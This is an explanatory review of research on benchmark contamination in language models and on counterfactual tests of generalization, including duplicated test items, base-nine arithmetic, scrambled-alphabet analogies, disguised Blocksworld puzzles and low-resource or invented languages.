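Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by looking for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. In the model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, n ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details. When the team ran the standard filters on the duplicates it had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

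The list-flattening question is only ten words long, so a filter that requires 13 consecutive matching words would miss even an exact copy if no surrounding text matched. Requiring fewer words would not help much, because the filter would then flag many unrelated exercises that share phrases like "write a function to find".

Filters can take meaning into account. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the judge's labels, and these caught 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates in held-out pairs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. That check covered 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs, and a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens would require far more comparisons.

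Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data, as ZebraLogic puzzles did in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The copies seem to have had a modest effect. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first, larger gain to better general reasoning, because the preference data contained no duplicates of the puzzles. They attribute the last 4.5 points to the copies.

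Comparing a model's scores on questions with and without duplicates in its training data is not enough to measure the effect of the duplicates. *Gaperon* (2025) reports such a comparison for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. About 24% of its questions appeared word for word in Olmo 2's training data, against 1% for the first Olmo, and Olmo 2 did 6.2 points better on those questions than on the rest. But Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on other data, also did better on them, by 14.2 points in the humanities. Llama's data may have contained the same questions, or questions that people copy around the web may be easier. To separate these explanations, researchers need to run an experiment in which they add the duplicates themselves.

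### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and further trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of the questions in one half, paired with worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark to look for shallow generalization, which is a gain on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

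The duplicates were either exact copies or rewritten items. For MuSR, a program had built each mystery from a tree of facts, so the team could generate a new story from the same tree. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the clues, shuffled them, or swapped the categories, such as replacing colors with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the question and wrote different code. As a control, they trained the model on texts from the corpus that were only similar to the test items. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points for ZebraLogic and 2 to 4 for the others.

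| Benchmark | Training material | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
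| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded, new code | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR fits the idea of shallow generalization best. The model gained about 20 points on both halves, so it must have learned something the mysteries have in common rather than recalling particular ones. They all come from one generator, which gives the suspects a means, a motive and an opportunity, and a model that learns to check for these can do so in every other story. Some of the gain probably also came from the teacher. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and its student reached about 87%. When the team used GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, the student reached about 82%.

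The evidence that the gain stopped at MuSR is weaker. The related benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it. If the puzzles are too hard for the model, its score would stay flat even if its reasoning had improved. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on exact copies raised accuracy, more on the trained half of the puzzles than on the other half. Paraphrases made almost no difference, and combining shuffling, swapping and paraphrasing lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The team suspects that this combination changed the puzzles too much. The results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the benchmark. The control, ARC Challenge, consists of grade-school exam questions,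 which have little in common with logic grids.

Training on reworded MBPP exercises did raise the score on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points, so the true gain could be from about 1 to 22 points. If the gain is real, the model became somewhat better at programming, which goes beyond shallow generalization. Exact copies produced no such gain, possibly because a model learns more about programming from several wordings and solutions of each exercise than from one version repeated.

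Training on texts that were merely similar to the test questions did not raise scores on any of the three benchmarks, and it lowered scores on ZebraLogic. This is evidence that the gains came from the duplicates specifically, not from extra training on the general subject.

### A more realistic dose

Training only on duplicates shows the effect they can have, but real post-training data contain far fewer. For MBPP, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 training texts per test question. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. They then trained three base models on the mixture for ten passes. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score 50%.

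| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Rewritten duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Rewritten duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. An earlier summary by one of the researchers, *soft contamination*, reported a gain of 13 to 19 points. The Olmo 3 result is fragile because there was no gain on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the model without duplicates falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

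The dose is also less natural than it sounds, because a duplication rate measured on MBPP may be much too high for MuSR. MBPP consists of tasks that thousands of people have programmed, such as flattening a list, while MuSR had no natural duplicates. Every mystery in the trained half also had duplicates at the same time, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training data, which the model went through ten times.

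Duplicates in pretraining may matter less, because the model may forget them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports experiments on models with up to 1.6 billion weights. Even when a model saw a test item 144 times, the effect could disappear if training continued beyond five times the amount of data given by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common rule for matching data to model size. Olmo 3's pretraining is far past that point. However, post-training data come last, so the model has less chance to forget them, and a general skill picked up from duplicates might last longer than the memory of any one item.

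### Giving every model the same practice

Removing all equivalents of test questions from the training data may be hopeless. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead propose giving every model the same large amount of practice before testing it. Their concern is broader than duplicates, because "training on the test task" includes any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't regard this as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare, since some have had more practice than others.

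They tried this on 56 base models, with MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. First they estimated how much better newer models did than older ones that had used the same amount of computation, by fitting the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to about half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant.

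Another experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main cause. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, and newer models had no real advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' lead nearly vanished when the list of options was removed. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily gaining more knowledge.

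Equal practice makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show how a model would do without practice. It is also expensive, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted in a 2024 version of the paper that suitable practice data don't exist for many tasks. After identical practice, models with more pretraining computation still did much better, so practice alone doesn't explain the scores, and what a model gets out of practice depends on what it learned beforehand. But more computation usually means both a larger model and more text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

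### Borrowing or ordinary learning

A student who learns to flatten a list from a textbook exercise and then does it in an exam has learned something, and it would be odd to say that a model has cheated when it does the same. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a version of this objection: developers may no longer need models to handle unfamiliar tasks if training can cover all the common ones. They reply that researchers should then say so openly, and that even very good interpolation between known cases may not fully substitute for generalization in practice. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking of benchmark gains, which they consider partly shallow but not illusory.

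Every MBPP question apparently has an equivalent in Olmo 3's training data, and closed models with larger corpora have probably seen at least as many. An MBPP score is therefore very poor evidence that a model can generalize to new problems, though it can still be good evidence that the model is useful for similar tasks, such as flattening lists.

It is most reasonable to call the gains borrowed when they are limited to items close to the training data, as when Olmo 3 trained on exact copies of MBPP problems and improved only on those. It is less reasonable when training on rewritten exercises improves the answers to other exercises, and perhaps to another benchmark. In that case the duplicates have worked like teaching material, and the remaining question is how widely the model can apply what it learned. Searching the corpus can't answer that, because it shows only that an equivalent problem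 was available. A model that solves the problem about 0s and 1s may have adapted the algorithm for sums from that training example, learned it from one of many others, or worked it out itself. To find out whether the example mattered, a developer would have to remove it and its equivalents and retrain the model.

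## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model with chosen examples removed from its training data, but they can give it a task on which the usual answers are wrong. The experimenter picks something models do well, such as adding two numbers, and changes one assumption behind it. The general procedure stays the same, so a model that has learned it should cope with the change. A model that has learned only the usual answers, or a shortcut that depends on the usual assumption, should do much worse.

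### Eleven tasks in two versions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried this with eleven tasks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied leaks in MATH-500.) They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under some conditions. Most benchmarks test many inputs under the default conditions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues kept the function and changed the conditions, and they call the result a counterfactual variant.

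Addition is the simplest case. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. Base nine has no digit 9, so a column is full when it reaches nine. In the ones column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the answer is 100. The procedure is the same in base ten, except that a column is full at ten. The team used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would get every one wrong.

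A model could also fail because it had not understood the changed rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked each model much simpler questions that depended on the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number follows numbers such as 18, where the right answer is 20. For programming, they invented a language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and asked for the item at index 4 of "qrstu". The right answer is "t", whereas Python would give "u".

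The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on eight of the tasks, with a prompt that asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
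| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a triple in the card game SET | Rule for numbers inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

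GPT-4 passed most of the checks, so misunderstanding explains little of the drop. In base nine, it failed 10% of the checks but 61% of the sums. The other models' results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 9.8% in base nine, but it also failed 23% of the checks.

Reciting the usual answers does not explain all the errors. Each chess opening was legal on exactly one of the two boards, so a model that kept judging by the ordinary board would have scored about 12% on the changed version. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had lost track of the position. But on the compass task it scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing, which would happen if it sometimes gave the usual directions.

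The models also tended to do better on more common variants. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 did better in both (60.2% and 74.0%) than in base 9, even though 9 is closer to 10. Of the altered guitar tunings, it did best on drop-D, which many guitarists use. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the default directions (84%), perhaps because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis. One would expect these patterns if performance depended partly on how often each version appeared in the training data.

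Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, and don't conclude that the models merely recited. Accuracy on most of the changed tasks was above chance, and models that did better under the usual rule generally did better under the changed one. They also admit that the two versions may differ in difficulty. A musician may find a note in an unfamiliar key by recalling it in the familiar one and transposing it, which takes an extra step. Similarly, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks a base-8 sum into converting the numbers to base ten, adding them, and converting the result back. A model that adds this way could make a mistake in either conversion, even if its ordinary addition is perfect.

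As sums got longer, GPT-4's accuracy in base ten declined slowly, from 98.2% with two digits to 83.4% with four, while in base nine it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base ten as a sign of memorization. Simple slips could produce the decline in base nine, since a model that got each digit right 62% of the time, independently, would score 38% on two digits and 15% on four. Such slips could not produce the much steeper declines in bases 11 and 16.

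### What worked examples changed

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues put solved sums in the prompt, each worked column by column with the carrying included. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on two-digit sums.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
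| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example nearly eliminated the gap between base 10 and base 8 but lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters these two bases use as extra digits caused the drop. With 16 examples, the gap between base 10 and base 9 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5.

Wu and colleagues stress the part of the gap that remained. They doubt that more examples would have closed it, because accuracy was leveling off. The part that the examples did close seems at least as important. The model's weights did not change, so GPT-4 must already have been able to follow the procedure in another base, at least when shown how. Its 38.6% accuracy without examples therefore understates what it could do, although it is a fair measure of its unaided performance.

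Neither score tests generalization to a completely new task, because explanations of other number bases are easy to find online. Wu and colleagues point out that their variants are less common in the training data than the defaults, but not absent from it. Failure on a variant is therefore evidence of a narrow skill, but a model could succeed because its training data included enough examples of the variant.

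All four models date from 2023. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Models that solve olympiad problems are very unlikely to struggle with two-digit sums in base nine, though this is an inference. Their results on the altered guitar tunings are harder to predict, since GPT-4 scored only 10% to 26% on those and 42.5% even with the standard tuning.

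### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

Wu and colleagues suspected that people could adapt to the changed rules if they had enough time, but did not test this. Researchers did test people in a dispute over letter-string analogies. In these puzzles, the solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m.

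Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 such puzzles, along with other kinds of analogy, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model matched or beat people in most settings, and they concluded that it had acquired the ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that comparing its scores with people's is not a suitable test of such a general ability. They introduced a version of the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, which the prompt gives in full. It begins x y l k w b f z t and later runs j r q a h v g m.

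Here is one problem in both alphabets. The letters in the two rows occupy the same positions in their alphabets.

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | m n o p → m n o r | d e f g → ? | d e f i |
| Scrambled | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t |

In both cases, the last letter moves forward two places. Anyone who understands this rule can solve the second problem by looking at the list, but it takes longer because nobody knows the scrambled alphabet by heart.

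Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets by moving between two and 20 letters, and others from non-letter symbols. They gave the same kinds of problem to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell furthest with the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of these problems right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%.

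The contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those where the third string was also longer or ran backwards. With one such complication, people scored 35.8% and GPT-3 scored 33.3%. Scores on these problems were low even with the ordinary alphabet, which left little room for a drop.

Lewis and Mitchell also varied a second kind of puzzle, a grid of digits with one empty cell. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Moving the empty cell from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. But a model that writes from left to right may find it harder to fill an empty cell in the middle of a grid than one at the end, so some of the drop could come from the format.

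Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet tests more than analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an arbitrary list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. So they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule from those numbers. On the problem in the table, it found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17 and applied the same step to the new string.

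GPT-4 did about as well as the people in the study when it could run code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. The paper's error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did just as well with a newly made alphabet, so it could not have relied on leaked answers.

Many of GPT-4's mistakes were also reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. Someone who thought the rule was to swap the second and fourth letters would answer h a q r j. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made, 23 followed an alternative rule of this kind.

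The reply makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could handle only analogies resembling its training data, but it does not show that counting was the whole problem. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, so either the code or the extra reasoning may have made the difference. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next and previous letter in each invented alphabet, which is nearly all the counting needed for puzzles with one-letter steps.

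Lewis and Mitchell showed that when these models had to answer at once, their success depended on a familiar alphabet in a way that people's did not. This result is solid, but it does not establish a general lack of analogical reasoning. People could take their time, whereas Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out prompts that ask the models for step-by-step reasoning, because the original claim was about solving new problems from a simple prompt.

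### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reran the scrambled-alphabet problems on five newer models, with 600 problems for each size of step. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
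| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People scored 51.5% on the problems with two-letter steps in the study by Webb and colleagues, and all the models except GLM-5.3 beat that score. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems is unknown for most of them. The missing test hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which scored so close to 100% that its gap is at most 0.8 points for one-letter steps and 2.7 points for two-letter steps.

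The missing control makes the weaker models' results hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter and steps of two. The scrambled alphabet could be the cause, or the model might do badly at such repairs in any alphabet. It may also have given defensible answers that were marked wrong, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its problems of this type, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule.

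The test problems may also have leaked into the training data, because Long and colleagues used the same scrambled alphabet as the earlier studies, and Webb and colleagues had put their problems online. A new alphabet would have been an easy safeguard. But GPT-5.4's accuracy on steps of one letter rose from 89.3% with low reasoning effort to 99.2% with high effort, and extra reasoning should not help that much if the model is simply recalling answers. The weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found on simple problems is therefore very probably gone, at least for the best model. The rerun did not include Lewis and Mitchell's symbol alphabets or displaced grid cells.

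### Likely and unlikely answers

Changing a rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. One way to avoid this is to keep the rule and vary only how probable the correct answer is as text. The idea comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which predicts that the training objective, next-token prediction, leaves traces in everything a model does. Accuracy should therefore depend on how probable the answer is, and to a lesser degree on how probable the input is, even in tasks where probability has no bearing on what is correct.

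Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. If each letter stands for the one before it in the alphabet, "uif dbu tbu" means "the cat sat". The decoding steps are the same even if the words are in a meaningless order. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

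Bayes' rule suggests why. For a coded message m and a possible answer a,

P(a | m) ∝ P(m | a) · P(a)

The first factor on the right is how well the answer fits the code, and the second is how probable the answer is as text. Suppose that, under a model's imperfect decoding, the correct but odd answer fits 100 times as well as a more natural sentence that is slightly wrong. If the natural sentence is 1,000 times as probable as text, it is 10 times as probable overall. With reliable decoding, the fit of any wrong answer would be practically zero, so it would be improbable overall however probable it was as text.

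Relying on probability in this way can be reasonable, as when a person deciphers smudged handwriting by considering what would make sense. But it means that the 51% includes some successful guesses, so the 13% is a better measure of how well GPT-4 could carry out the procedure. These figures are for a 2023 model and may not apply to reasoning models, which can write out the decoding letter by letter and check it before they answer.

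### Blocksworld under other names

The disguised Blocksworld puzzles also keep the rules and change only the names. In the best-known version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the table becomes a "planet". The solver can unstack a block only if it is clear, and *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) shows this condition reworded as "the object I am feasting is a province". The prompt still gives every rule, so a solver who ignores the words' usual meanings has all the necessary information.

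In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 plain puzzles, one of 600 with these misleading words, and none with random names. When the prompt used a formal planning language instead of English, it solved 106 plain puzzles and three disguised ones. In *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 puzzles with misleading words and 12 with random names, both less than 5% of the total.

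One experiment in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* comes close to showing a model reciting its training data. The researchers trained a model to write plans, without any disguised puzzles in the training data, and then tested it on a disguised version of Blocksworld. None of its plans were valid, and it tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the original Blocksworld actions.

Reasoning models have since closed much of the gap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall drop was small. On Blocksworld alone, Corrêa and colleagues found large differences between models.

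| Model | Plain (of 45) | Disguised (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |

With 45 puzzles, a difference of three or four could easily be chance, so the disguise had no clear effect on any of the Gemini models. DeepSeek-R1's drop is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more on some other kinds of puzzle, most of all Floortile, where its score fell from 25 to 18.

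A more gradual version of the test shows that some models still have the old weakness. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 small Blocksworld puzzles in which a growing share of the action and relation names were replaced with meaningless strings.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans (%) |
|---|---|
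| 0% | 67.5 |
| 25% | 62.5 |
| 50% | 47.5 |
| 75% | 37.5 |
| 100% | 40.0 |

The total drop is 27.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 49 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The model attempted every puzzle, but its plans failed because they contained malformed actions or actions that the rules did not allow at that point. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the change in vocabulary, since the shortest solution to each puzzle stayed the same. Nothing else changed, so they are right that the vocabulary caused the drop, but the reason could be the extra work of tracking meaningless names rather than a reliance on familiar patterns.

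Changing the names has a different weakness as a test of the strongest models. A model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can recognize Blocksworld without its usual names. That takes some abstraction, and GPT-4 could hardly do it at all, but a model that recognizes the puzzle is then solving one that textbooks have explained for decades. New names alone therefore can't show whether the model could plan in a world whose rules it had never encountered.

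## Languages the model has only read about

A model that recognizes Blocksworld under new names can reuse solutions from its training data. It has much less relevant training data to draw on when it translates a language that hardly appears on the web. Researchers can put a description of such a language in the prompt and test whether the model learns to use the language.

### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with few speakers and, as *Cartridges* (2025) puts it, "virtually no web presence". In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a Kalamang benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The prompt contains a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 sentence pairs, and the model translates 50 short sentences from Kalamang to English and 50 from English to Kalamang. For comparison, a person who did not speak Kalamang studied the same materials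 and took the same test.

Google's Gemini 1.5 was one of the few models at the time that could take in a whole book at once, because its prompts could hold a million tokens. In 2024 its developers used the benchmark to show what such long prompts make possible. The results suggested that a model could read a grammar of a language it had never seen and learn to translate that language.

The human comparison is unreliable. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the person could have learned from the test sentences while working through them. In Google's evaluation, that person also rated both their own translations and the model's, without being fluent in the language.

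### Explanations or examples

A grammar book explains the rules and gives example sentences with translations, and a model could learn from either. Aycock and colleagues therefore split the Kalamang book into about 81,000 words of explanation and 18,000 words of examples. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model.

They scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a reference translation:

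F = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of character and word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the model's translation. The sequences are up to six characters or two words long.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
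| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. The book's explanations alone did no better than a plain word list.

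Vocabulary seems to account for most of this. Each prompt's score closely tracked the share of the test's words that it contained. One sentence from the book shows why. It begins "bal se sor=at na", where "bal" means "dog", "sor" means "fish", "na" means "eat", and "=at" marks the object. Someone who knew only those three words would correctly guess that the dog ate the fish, without knowing what "=at" does.

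Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation program, which cannot read explanations, on the book's example sentences for about an hour. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, nearly matching the 34.4 Gemini scored with the whole book. It was further behind Gemini when translating into English, at 28.6. For Guarani, which Gemini could already translate a little, the whole book made Gemini's translations worse. Gemini scored 26.6 into Guarani with no materials, 25.8 with the book's examples and 22.2 with the whole book.

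Because overlap scores depend more on the right words than on the right grammar, the researchers also tried tasks that test grammar directly. In one, the model had to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. It got 45.4% right with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. With the examples and a list of Kalamang's grammatical features, such as word order, it got 46.1%. The researchers conclude that models can use grammatical information if it comes in the right form. But a gain of 0.7 points on a test of 447 words could easily be due to chance.

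The Kalamang results are therefore evidence that a model can learn from examples in its prompt, but hardly any evidence that it can learn from stated rules. They don't show that it can't learn from rules, and Aycock and colleagues say their findings do not mean models cannot understand books. The grammar's author wrote for linguists, not learners, and the study tested two small language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A current model may have trained on the grammar, the dictionary and the benchmark, which have all been public for years, so a rerun would be hard to interpret.

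### Rules without examples

An invented language avoids both difficulties, since nobody has published anything in it and the experimenter can state its rules without giving examples. Zimmerman and colleagues used such languages to test the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. They chose rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text, so that a model relying only on surface patterns would produce incorrect results.

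They tested five configurations: GPT-4o (which their table of model details lists as the older GPT-4), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, OLMo 2 32B, and the base version of Llama 3 70B. Each produced 50 separate outputs per rule, from prompts that stated the rule in up to three wordings.

In the hardest task, the model must translate two sentences into a language made of digits: "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The prompt gives about 17 rules. Zero is a space, 3 is a pronoun, 7 is a male parent, 8 is a cat and 9 is the verb "to be". A 5 makes a pronoun or parent female but puts a verb in the past tense. Possession is 4 after a pronoun and 6 after any other word. An exclamation mark on the verb means a happy feeling, a hash sign means a sad one, and a dash ends the sentence.

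| English | Her | mother's | cat | was happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 354 | 756 | 8 | 95! |

With zeros for the spaces and a dash at the end, the first sentence becomes `354075608095!-` and the second becomes `3408607095#-`. The prompt spells the numbers out as words, so a model can't copy the digits from it.

A second translation task uses letters and invented verb endings. Two other tasks ask for a story in English with an extra, irrelevant verb in each clause, marked with the ending "-qw". The prompt for one of them also says that the extra verb should have nothing to do with the first. The table gives the median similarity of each translation to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. It also gives the median similarity in meaning between the paired verbs under each story prompt.

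| Model | Letter language | Digit language | Verb pairs: "irrelevant" → "unrelated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.91 → 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 → 0.34 |

Qwen with thinking was the only one of the five configurations to get any translations into the digit language exactly right. By a count of the outputs in the paper's appendix, it got about five of 50, and several more were missing a single digit, often the 4 that turns "she" into "her". Qwen with thinking and Qwen without it have the same weights, so nearly all the difference between them in the digit language comes from letting the model write out its reasoning first.

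One extra instruction made every model choose verbs that were much less closely related, although verbs that occur together in ordinary English tend to be related.

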